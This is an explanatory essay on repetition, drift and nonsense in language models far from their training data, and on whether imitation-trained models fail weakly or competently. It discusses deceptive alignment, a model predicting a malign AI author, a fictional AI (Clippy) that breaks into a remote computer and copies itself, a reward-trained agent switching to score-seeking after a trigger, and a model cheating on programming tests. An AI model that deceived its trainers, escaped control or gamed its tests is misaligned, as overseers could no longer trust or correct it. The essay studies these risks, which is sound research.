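# Repetition, drift and incoherence in language models far from their training data

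## How a language model writes, and how it leaves its training data

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Software then picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their output this way, and most of it reads as though a person had written it. But a model may also repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit, drift from its subject, or produce strings of words that make no sense. Researchers call this degeneration. It is a particular worry when the context is off-distribution, which means unlike the contexts in the model's training data.

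Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced systems that learn by imitating humans would probably not cause human extinction. Some people have a related expectation that a system that only imitates would fail by breaking down, such as by getting stuck in a loop, rather than by competently pursuing a wrong goal. Whether real degeneration supports that expectation depends a good deal on which models produce the text and how they produce it.

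### Next-token prediction

A language model splits the probability of a whole text into a chain of small predictions:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In training, an algorithm goes through existing text, mostly by human authors, and at every position adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. More exactly, training maximises the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. A probability of 0.5 for the correct token adds −0.69 to the sum, 0.01 adds −4.6, and zero adds minus infinity. Because the penalty for ruling out a token that did come next is so severe, a trained model gives at least a little probability to almost every token in its vocabulary.

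An imitation learner is trained to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation, with no reward for results. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes language modelling in these terms, with the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the human author as the demonstrator. Under this description, training on next tokens is equivalent to behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a learner studies records of an expert's actions and never acts itself until training is over. The standard example outside language is a driving program that learns only from recordings of human drivers.

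According to *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), when an imitator succeeds, events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along. For text, this means a continuation that could pass for the human author's own. Repetition can meet this standard, since names recur in any long article and songs have choruses, but a news report that states one sentence forty times does not.

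Describing a language model as an imitator needs two qualifications. First, a pretrained model learns from a great many authors rather than a single demonstrator, so the context has to determine which sort of author it imitates next. Second, prediction may go beyond imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it copies, whereas a predictor could produce text that no human in its data would have written, if the context implied that a person who would write it existed. Imitation and prediction coincide on the training data but can differ outside it, where degeneration is at issue.

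### From probabilities to text

The model produces only probabilities. A separate step, decoding, turns them into text, and the same model can look fluent or broken depending on the decoding settings. Suppose the text so far is "The harbour was quiet in the" and, to keep the arithmetic small, only six tokens can follow. The second column shows the model's probabilities before decoding, with numbers invented for this example.

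| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| morning | 50% | 74.6% | 33.1% | 52.6% |
| evening | 25% | 18.7% | 23.4% | 26.3% |
| early | 12% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| winter | 8% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 8.4% |
| rain | 4% | 0.5% | 9.4% | 0 |
| spreadsheet | 1% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "morning" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "evening" a quarter of the time. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Raising the temperature above 1 makes improbable tokens more likely. At temperature 2, the absurd "spreadsheet" rises from one draw in a hundred to about one in twenty-one. Lowering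 the temperature below 1 makes the most probable token more likely, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a remedy for degenerate text in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. With p at 0.9, the first three tokens in the table reach only 87%, so "winter" is kept as well, while "rain" and "spreadsheet" are dropped. Discarding unlikely tokens matters because the chance of picking one grows with the length of the passage. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, and even if together they held only 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage sampled without this cutoff would contain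 at least one of them 87% of the time.

These settings are still in use. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the company's usual top-p threshold for its Claude models as 0.99 or 0.999, which removes only the least likely tokens. Qwen's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 when Qwen3 models reason at length, and warn against greedy decoding in that mode because it can cause "endless repetitions". So a report of a loop is hard to interpret without knowing the decoding settings.

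Faults in the infrastructure that runs a model can also produce nonsense that looks much like degeneration. Anthropic traced one such case, in August 2025, to a faulty configuration on some of its servers. The fault occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some users who had asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

### Kinds of model

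Imitators are expected to fail weakly, but many of the models people use today have had other training as well. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the differences clearly because its developers published every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how one pretrained model became several others.

A pretrained model, or base model, has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, rather than an answer. Olmo 3's base models processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens in their main stage of pretraining, followed by 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage and a shorter stage on long documents.

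An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to respond to requests. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example requests with good answers. The model is still learning to imitate text, though some of that text may be the output of other models. A second step, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The Instruct branch of Olmo 3 went through both steps, then some reinforcement learning.

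A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Olmo 3 Think first learned to do this through supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and later had reinforcement learning. An intermediate version, Think-SFT, therefore reasons at length but has had no reinforcement learning of its own. This lets researchers study long reasoning separately from reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including reasoning versions whose chain of thought the experimenters suppressed.

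In reinforcement learning, the model no longer learns by imitation. It produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them (for instance by checking the result of a sum or running a piece of code), and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The score does not depend on whether a human would have written the answer. In the RL-Zero branch of Olmo 3, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it first.

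Researchers disagree about how far such a model remains an imitator. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all current leading language models as reinforcement learners that are penalized for departing from the probabilities of a purely predictive base model. But according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think had no such penalty.

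A "pretrained" model may also have learned from text that looks like a chatbot's output. The base version of Olmo 3, for example, was trained on midtraining data that deliberately included instructions and chains of thought to prepare it for later stages. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research on degeneration, learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages, so its loops are purer evidence about imitation of human text. When a reasoning model loops, the cause could be pretraining, the worked examples or the rewards, and the loop alone isn't enough to determine which.

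### Two routes off-distribution

An unusual prompt can take a model outside its training data. The prompt has to differ in kind from the training text, since almost any long prompt is new in its exact wording. An extreme case is random text, which people hardly ever write. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model "sentences" made of tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Milder cases include a question that rests on an invented fact, or a log file far longer than any training document. Whether a prompt is unusual also depends on the model, since a bare request is ordinary input for an instruction-tuned model but may be odd for a base model.

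A model can also leave its training data without a strange prompt. During pretraining, the context at every position is what the author wrote, even where the model would have predicted something else. When the model generates text, the context fills up with its own choices, which it never saw when training on human text. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. Arora and colleagues describe how it might compound, with one poorly chosen token making the context slightly unfamiliar, the next prediction getting worse as a result, and the context moving further from anything a human would have written. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare it to a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. Repetition illustrates how quickly a model can reach a context that is rare in human text. Xu and colleagues put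 the rate of consecutive sentence repetition at 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, so a model that has just written the same sentence twice has very few human examples of what comes next.

The second route is not inevitable. If a model's probabilities exactly matched those of human writers, and the software sampled from them without alteration, its output would be statistically the same as human text, and using that output as input would do no harm. Real models don't match human writers exactly. Even with a perfect model, decoding can make the output differ from human text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely outcome, predicts an endless run of heads that the coin would never produce. Researchers disagree about how much harm the mismatch does in practice. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reported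 negative results and questioned whether it is a serious problem.

Reinforcement learning changes this, because the model generates whole answers during training and is scored on them. Its own output then resembles text it was trained on, at least for tasks and lengths like the ones in training. For other tasks or longer answers, its output may again be unlike its training data.

### What counts as a weak failure

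Three invented continuations of the sentence "The lighthouse had stood dark for eleven years" show the main forms of degeneration.

A model in a repetition loop might write, "The council said it would repair the lamp. The council said it would repair the lamp. The council said it would repair the lamp."

This passage is an example of drift: "The council hired a firm from the next town to repair the lamp. The firm also made bicycles. A bicycle needs little care if the chain stays dry. To clean the chain, mix one part soap with ten parts water."

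*Nonsense:* "The lamp elected its stairs on Thursday, seven of whom were salt. Pier accordion, said the eleventh, and the dark had receipts."

None of these failures looks dangerous, but explaining why and testing that impression requires a definition. A low-power failure meets four conditions. It serves no goal, meaning that the output does not work towards any result, intended or not. It has little effect outside the text. It is easy to notice, so an ordinary user or a simple automatic check would catch it before it did harm. Finally, the system does not resist correction, so stopping the run, rewording the prompt or changing a setting ends the failure.

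A failure can meet one condition but not another. The loop above is harmless on a screen, but the same aimless loop has a considerable effect if the model is an agent acting through tools and each repetition sends an email or places an order. Drift is harder to notice than a loop. Every sentence in the lighthouse example is fluent and follows from the one before, so a reader who started at the bicycles would see nothing wrong. A confident but false figure in a medical answer may serve no goal and still be hard to spot and harmful. Some loops are hard to stop because they return after every restart, although they do not act against the person trying to stop them.

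The opposite of this is a competent failure, in which a system skilfully pursues something it should not. Many kinds of failure lie between these extremes, and knowing that a failure is aimless is not enough to place it among them. Does degeneration meet all four conditions, and in which kinds of model?

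## The view that an imitator without guidance fails weakly

There are two arguments that an imitator will fail weakly. One is about systems that imitate humans well, and Cohen and Hutter have published it in detail. The other is about systems that imitate badly, so it is the one that applies to degeneration, but it exists mostly as scattered remarks in online discussions of AI risk.

### Why a good imitator would be safe

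Cohen and Hutter conclude that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not take control of humanity and let it die out. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

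The argument rests on the goal of training, which for an imitator is to be indistinguishable from humans. Cohen and Hutter regard this as a safe goal. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and similar long-term planners, which designers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". If seizing control were the surest way to a high score, such an agent could do so and still succeed by the standard of its training, whereas an imitator that did so would be making a glaring error.

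The historical premise, that no human has taken control of humanity, may be true only because no human has been able to. In that case, history is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. This objection applies less to the premise about extinction, which concerns what people would accept rather than what they have managed to do. A close imitator would also have the limits of human ability, since producing a plan that no human could devise would be poor imitation.

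This argument assumes that the system imitates humans well. Once the system produces something that no human would, the argument no longer applies and can't be used to predict what the system will do instead. Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper is a reply to six accounts of how an advanced imitator might become dangerous, and they don't discuss repetition, nonsense or any other behaviour of a poor imitator. A model that writes the same sentence forty times is outside the scope of their argument, so its loop neither supports nor undermines it. They ask anyone who describes how imitation might fail to show that every step is plausible. It seems fair to ask the same of anyone who claims that its failures will be mild.

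### From bad imitation to weak failure

The further argument, which degeneration is meant to support, has four steps:

1. Training scores a pretrained model on how well it matches text, and never on results.
2. Where the training data give little guidance, the model therefore has no goal to fall back on.
3. Its errors there are undirected, meaning that they do not push towards any particular outcome.
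4. Undirected errors seldom add up to anything dangerous.

The chain as a whole is a reconstruction, although several people have defended parts of it in their own words.

Training ignores results because next-token prediction scores only how well the model predicts the text. If the training text includes an email meant to persuade a bank to transfer money, whether the bank paid has no effect on the score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues from the simplicity of this objective that predictive models present the easiest "inner alignment" problem its authors know of. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system really pursues the objective it was trained on. However, the paper calls the problem easy only by comparison, and it recommends setting up the context carefully so that the model predicts humans and not, for instance, a malicious AI.

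An online *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" defends the further claim that a model trained in this way has no goals of its own. The FAQ describes a language model as a process that narrows down possibilities, first to those that fit a character and then to those that fit the next token. It says this process "has no reason to care about external world states", even when the character it writes has strong preferences about them. On this account, a model can write a jewel thief who wants a diamond without having that desire. Even if the model has no goals, a context could still call up a character with dangerous aims.

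In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an online dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist compares a language model to an actress who plays a drunk while staying sober and pursuing her own ends. The optimist replies, "Language models aren't an agent that has a model. The model is the model." A commenter on another such dialogue, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, similarly objects that the actress comparison presupposes "some agentic homunculus inside GPT-4". If they are right, there is no hidden agent to start pursuing its own ends when the imitation breaks down. But these are arguments about how best to describe a model, and whether pretrained models contain anything like an optimiser is partly an empirical question.

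The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes an argument close to the third step, which the forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes. He is concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. He writes that when a model is produced by gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers, "its behavior can only be intelligent when it is exercised on the training distribution". Gradient descent improves only what affects performance on the training data, so a part of the model that never does anything there has no way of becoming skilful.

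The post's full title also includes the question of whether an agent could abandon its goals off-distribution "without losing capabilities". If no agent could, a system would lose its competence and its good behaviour together. Repetition loops look like an example, since a base model stuck in one no longer writes as a human would or does anything useful.

But Christiano's conclusion is weaker than the one this argument needs. He infers that a malign failure must use machinery that also runs on the training data, "just under different conditions". A language model may have a lot of such machinery, because predicting human text well exercises some ability to produce the plans, lies, sales pitches and working computer code it contains. His reasoning rules out a skill that appears from nowhere in a strange context, but a skill learned from ordinary text could still operate in the wrong place.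 The claim that errors far from the data are undirected is therefore a reconstruction and the least secure part of the argument.

Undirected failures aren't necessarily random. Under greedy decoding, a model given the same prompt will normally produce the same loop every time. This regularity doesn't show that the loop serves a goal, since a faulty printer can also smear every page in the same spot.

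Suppose a disaster requires twelve actions in the right order, with ten options at each step. A system that chooses at random completes the sequence, on average, once in a trillion attempts. A system that is trying to complete it, and gets each action right nine times in ten, succeeds in 28% of attempts. Taking control of humanity would surely require far more than twelve coordinated actions, so aimless errors are very unlikely to lead to it.

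Other harms, such as accidents, can take only one action, so they are much more likely than an elaborate scheme to happen by chance. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of issuing a destructive command at each step, it has a 63% chance of issuing at least one over 10,000 steps.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the optimist offers some evidence that scattered errors do little damage. She cites experiments in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why mistakes by the people who rate an AI's answers shouldn't likewise cause only "a small performance reduction". The comparison is loose because it concerns faulty training data and human ratings rather than the output of a pretrained model. It also depends on how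 the mistakes are distributed. One reply on the page cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that human raters make systematic errors, which do not cancel out.

Another defence of imitators does not assume that their errors are undirected. A participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* considers an imitator that has learned how humans plan but not yet what they want, so that it plans like a human towards some inhuman goal. The participant does not expect a catastrophe, because "human-like planning in the service of very roughly human-like goals" seems nothing like taking over the world. This failure would be limited by human ability, but it would still be purposeful. An imitator that committed fraud as skilfully as an ordinary fraudster would not threaten human survival, but it would still be failing competently. So one can agree that imitators do not pose an extinction risk and still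 reject the view that they fail weakly.

### An imitator that asks for help

The closest formal work to this view, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by Cohen and colleagues, takes a different approach. It prevents an imitator from acting where it has too little guidance by handing the decision back to the demonstrator when the imitator is uncertain. The method is meant for settings that never restart, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

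Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell on how quickly an imitator's mistakes can multiply. If the imitator errs at a rate of ε per action in the situations a demonstrator would reach, it makes at most T²ε errors when it acts alone for T steps. With one error per 1,000 actions and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound allows 1,000 errors, or one at every step, whereas a simple count would suggest one in total. This is a worst case, and it concerns only the number of errors, not their direction.

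The new learner begins with many candidate models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's choices well and falls when it predicts them badly. At every step, the learner keeps only the models it takes seriously. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance. For each possible action, the learner then takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives:

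P(imitator takes action a itself) = the minimum, over the remaining models, of P(demonstrator takes a)

Because these are minimums, they usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, θ, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose a shopkeeper wants software to imitate how she answers complaints. The software has three models of her, with weights of 60% for A, 38% for B and 2% for C, and α is 0.05. The software ignores model C because its weight is below the required 5%. The table gives invented probabilities for a familiar complaint about a chipped mug and a strange one from a customer who wants to return a mug after thirty years.

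| Complaint | Source of the probabilities | Refund | Replace | Refuse | Ask the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped mug | Model A | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Chipped mug | Model B | 45% | 45% | 10% | – |
| Chipped mug | Imitator | 45% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Thirty-year-old mug | Model A | 85% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Thirty-year-old mug | Model B | 5% | 10% | 85% | – |
| Thirty-year-old mug | Imitator | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% |

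The models agree about the chipped mug, so the software nearly always answers by itself. They have little experience relevant to the old mug and disagree about it, so the software asks for help four times in five.

Now suppose that model A is correct. The software refuses the customer with the old mug by itself in 10% of cases. It asks the shopkeeper in another 80%, and the shopkeeper refuses a tenth of those, so the customer is refused 18% of the time in total. If the software had averaged A and B by weight, it would have refused 39% of the time, almost four times as often as the shopkeeper. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as long as the correct model is among those the learner treats as plausible, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as probable as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. Here the limit is 1.8 times 10%, or 18%, which the example reaches exactly.

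They also tested the method on an imaginary travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. The learner had to work out how often each client wanted each of four features, such as a Michelin star, and a client would quit once the recommendations clearly failed to match those wishes. The learner considered 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. Only three steps in eight involve a client request, so the learner asked for help on roughly 4% of client requests.

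The mathematical guarantees are much looser than this result suggests. One theorem shows that requests for help must become rarer over time, because the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

where w is the initial weight of the correct model. In the restaurant example there are 17 possible actions and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If every model starts with equal weight, the limit comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum could never exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway, so the theorem says nothing useful about this case, and the low number of requests is an experimental finding.

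Another theorem shows that an event very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. However, the theorem's upper limit on the imitator's probability falls slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls. For extremely rare events, squaring the demonstrator's probability, for example from one in a million to one in a trillion, cuts the limit only to about an eighth of its previous value. Finally, the proofs assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings.

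Ordinary language models have no step that hands the next choice to a human author. Their probabilities always add up to one, so the decoding software picks a token at every position, even where the training data give almost no guidance. A model can write "I don't know", but those words are also predicted text, and the software still picks the token that follows them. The learner avoids disaster by not acting alone in unfamiliar situations, so its guarantees give no reason to think that an imitator acting alone there would be harmless.

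### What the view predicts

If errors far from the training data are undirected, a pretrained model in a very unusual context should produce loops, drift or noise rather than skilled action towards a goal that nobody intended. As the context becomes stranger, the model should get worse both at writing like a human and at carrying out a plan.

Fluent text alone would not refute this view, since drifting text is fluent too. A clear counterexample would be a pretrained model that left its subject and then worked effectively, over many steps, towards a goal that the prompt did not call for and no likely author of the text would have pursued. The view also allows for models that write villains. If a prompt opens a crime novel and the model continues with a careful burglary, it is successfully imitating a crime novelist.

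The view also predicts that failures across many contexts will not be directed at a goal. If researchers gave a base model a hundred unrelated and very odd prompts, it could loop on a different phrase each time or on the same phrase every time, and either result would fit the prediction as long as the repetition served no purpose. Continuations that kept turning into competent attempts to obtain passwords would contradict it, because those errors would be directed at a goal.

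These predictions don't automatically apply to a model trained with reinforcement learning, because that training may have rewarded results. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a penalty for moving too far from the base model can fail to restore the protection when the base model only predicts trusted behaviour. They propose a stricter theoretical rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A reasoning model that cheats on a programming test to raise its score is failing competently, but this does not refute a prediction about models that have learned only to imitate.

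## The view that an imitator can fail competently

On the opposing view, an imitator in an unfamiliar context may remain skilled but pursue the wrong aim. This could happen because a language model relies on different evidence for each. It gets practice at predicting plans from nearly every author in its training data, but it has to infer what a particular author wants from the context each time. An unfamiliar context may offer poor clues to the aim without reducing the skill. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes a similar position, that people can steer one capable predictor towards many different targets.

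If this view is right, a model's errors far from its training data may not be random. A model that plans well towards the wrong goal makes errors that all lead towards that goal.

### A planner learned slightly wrong

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, by the AI researcher David Krueger (2019), makes a short argument of this kind. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. The approximation won't be exact, so imitation might produce a system that plans towards something other than what the human wanted. Such a planner seems likely to be dangerous and to have instrumental goals, which are sub-goals that help with almost any final goal, such as getting money or staying switched on.

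In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, and an AI infers the same planning process without the limit. A hypothetical warehouse manager, for instance, might buy equipment only if it pays for itself within three years.

| Purchase | Cost | Saving per year | Manager's three-year rule | Same rule, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label printer | £400 | £300 | Buy | Buy |
| Lobby fountain | £5,000 | £0 | Refuse | Refuse |
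| Conveyor that lasts 20 years | £60,000 | £10,000 | Refuse | Buy |

If the records contain only purchases like the printer and the fountain, an imitator can't tell which rule the manager follows. When the conveyor comes up, the imitator may place an order she would never have placed. It would do so competently, choosing a sensible supplier and filling in the form correctly.

A conveyor is not catastrophic in itself, but the worry is that a planner with no time limit has reasons to secure resources and its own continued operation far into the future. Krueger is tentative. He allows that mistakes in imitating a human may be fairly harmless, and that developers might restrict the kinds of model they train to avoid producing planners. He also notes that a person may know things about the situation that the imitator doesn't, in which case the solution it learns may be very different.

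Cohen and Hutter answer a version of the argument in which the imitator concludes that people pursue their goals optimally, because "do X optimally" is a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". They find it odd that a system clever enough to take over the world could not tell human planning from optimal planning. A person who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first seize control of the world to make sure the wording is right, as an optimal planner might. An explanation in which people behave like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few special ones would be a cumbersome account of the whole dataset.

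They also reject the idea that a wrong explanation could survive by being close to the right one. Training favors explanations that fit the data, so if a small change would improve the fit, an advanced learner will probably make it. The scoring rule for next-token prediction gives this argument some support. Suppose the records include one refused conveyor, and the imitator with no time limit had given that refusal a probability of 1%. That imitator loses 4.6 points of log probability on this case, while one that gave the refusal 99% loses 0.01, so a few such cases would be enough to decide between them.

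The reply is weaker where no human data exist. If nobody in the records ever faced a purchase with a slow return, both rules fit the records perfectly, and the manager's is if anything more complicated, since it includes a time limit. A language model has wider evidence than the records of one warehouse, including many texts in which people turn down slow investments. The cases that remain open are the ones no human has faced or written about. In those cases, Cohen and Hutter's argument is still strong against the wild hypothesis that people are world-conquering optimisers, but it is much weaker against a modest error about what people want, which would be enough for a competent failure.

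### Planners inside the predictor

Other arguments place the danger in a part of the system that does its own planning. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way somewhere. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only returns a plan. If the routine works out which emails and bank payments would get some computers manufactured, no computers appear until something sends the emails and makes the payments. In an agent, software does act on what the model writes, so the reply depends on the model's output still being a prediction of what a human would do, rather than the routine's own plan.

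Cohen and Hutter give a related answer to an older argument of Yudkowsky's, that the part of a predictor that directs its attention might seize outside resources to do the job better. They reply that such a part has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest account of its actions is that they don't affect the outside world. Paul Christiano suggests that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert a few well-timed mistakes. Cohen and Hutter think a simpler explanation of the same data would leave the beings out.

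The best-known argument in this family is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In this scenario, a part of the network with its own goal imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues the goal later. Cohen and Hutter object that this part's only useful function during training is to approve the work of whichever part does the imitating, which they say a "rock could do". Training should therefore gradually remove it or put the same machinery to better use. They don't claim their argument is conclusive, because it depends on how developers build future networks.

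### Predicting a dangerous author

A pretrained model can fail competently even if it has no hidden planner and imitates accurately. It continues a text as the text's likely author would, so if the context suggests a dangerous author, an accurate continuation may be dangerous.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* focuses mainly on AI authors and uses chess to illustrate the problem. An exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. The same inference applies to any text that seems too good or too odd for a human to have written.

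Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to the hypothesis that an advanced AI wrote a given document. If the document is an ordinary research report, which a human author would produce one time in 100 and the AI one time in ten, the model should raise that probability to only 0.1%. If the document instead claims, convincingly, to solve a famous open problem, and a human would produce such a document one time in a million and the AI still one time in ten, the probability rises to 91%. A model prompted for work beyond any human's ability may therefore predict what an AI would write, even though the user never asked for that.

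The AI that the model predicts may be malign. This can happen even if the model has never read text by a malign AI, because it only needs to be able to represent the possibility of one. The model does not have to be superintelligent either. It would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, and the same applies to the model. One safeguard the paper considers is to ask only for work that a human could have done, because a human is still the most likely author of such work.

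A model's own output can supply the same clue. In one example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 continued an article about the future of AI and attributed it to "an AI writer". The model gave a different answer when the authorship question came at the beginning of the article, so the text in between may have changed the prediction. The example is weak evidence at best, because this model had received further training after pretraining, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

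Still, the idea gives a rival account of what happens when a model reads a lot of its own text. The model may treat the text as evidence of a machine author and continue fluently in that character, so the text may not decay at all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also describes a case in which the model treats itself as the author. Any continuation is then a correct prediction, because the model is predicting its own output. This makes it very hard to guarantee anything about what it writes, though the paper argues that developers will probably fix the problem anyway, since such a model would be useless for most purposes.

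A footnote in the same paper contains a small piece of evidence for the other side. It reports trying some of the paper's prompts, which included the title of a supposed full solution to AI alignment, on davinci, a GPT-3 model with pretraining only. Prompts of this sort were supposed to elicit a malign superintelligence, but at temperature zero davinci tended to produce repetition and memorised text. Greedy decoding may well explain that, and a model from 2020 was probably too weak to support a strong inference.

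### Whether a story can contain a working plan

Gwern Branwen (2022), in the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, imagines a system called HQU that applies this kind of inference to itself. HQU processes an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy. Clippy's history resembles HQU's own, so the hypothesis "I am Clippy" slightly improves HQU's predictions, and HQU gives it a probability of about 0.001%. HQU then begins to favour actions that Clippy would take and counts them as further evidence. The probability climbs past 0.1%, and HQU soon breaks into a remote computer and copies itself there.

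HQU's designers also trained it on rewards, however, so it is not a pure imitator. The tiny probability matters in the story because Clippy would collect an enormous reward. A model trained without rewards that assigned the same hypothesis a probability of 0.001% would write like Clippy about once in 100,000 attempts.

Cohen and Hutter consider the argument without the rewards and make two objections. First, an imitator trained on human data is unlikely to treat its context as part of a story about a superintelligence unless the prompt begins one, which a user could do deliberately. Second, if the prompt does begin one, the model imitates a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. That author can describe a strategy in broad terms, and it will work in the story because the author says so. If a person wrote such a story and the character's actions were carried out over a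 real internet connection, they would not endanger the real world.

According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an imitator typically outdoes its source only in speed and consistency. But a pretrained model's sources include chemists, locksmiths, fraud investigators and network engineers, so it has more knowledge to draw on than any novelist. To imitate a novelist accurately, it should leave out what the novelist wouldn't know and write a burglary that would fail. An agent's context, however, is full of real error messages and file listings, which few novelists would invent at such length, so the likelier author is someone at a keyboard who knows the system. If the likelier author is an AI, human limits don't apply to the character at all, but the model's guess at what that AI would write is still limited by the model's own ability.

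Cohen and Hutter's second objection therefore works well against a plan to take over the world, since no human has ever succeeded at one. It is weak against fraud, blackmail and computer break-ins, because human writing describes many that succeeded.

### Imitation as a restraint on reward training

The most exact result on this side of the argument is about imitators combined with reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain why a penalty for moving away from the base model may fail to restrain a model trained on rewards.

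The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is the average, over what the trained agent does, of

log (agent's probability of the behaviour / base model's probability of it)

If an agent always does something that the base model would do 1% of the time, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6 nats. If the base model would never do it, the penalty is infinite, which rules the behaviour out. How strongly the penalty restrains the agent therefore depends on how close to zero the base model puts the probability of the behaviour that developers fear.

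An agent can be close to an imitator and still be far from the person it imitates. Suppose a clerk never lies, and an imitation of her lies once in 1,000 conversations. The imitation is excellent by the KL measure, since the clerk's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly receives no penalty, yet its divergence from the clerk is infinite because it sometimes lies and she never does.

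An ideal imitator can't avoid such slips in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian one, which considers every computer program that might have generated the demonstrator's behaviour. Shorter programs start with more weight, each extra bit of length halves it, and programs lose weight when they predict badly. Now compare two of them:

1. Do what the demonstrator does.
2. Do what the demonstrator does until event E happens, then do whatever earns the highest score.

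If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data counts against the second. It has less weight only because it is longer. If it is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and an agent that wants to follow it once E occurs faces a penalty of roughly 14 nats. The agent pays nearly all of that at the start. After a few score-seeking actions, the imitator itself expects more of the same, and carrying on costs almost nothing. (Twenty bits is unrealistically short for a program that includes a planner.)

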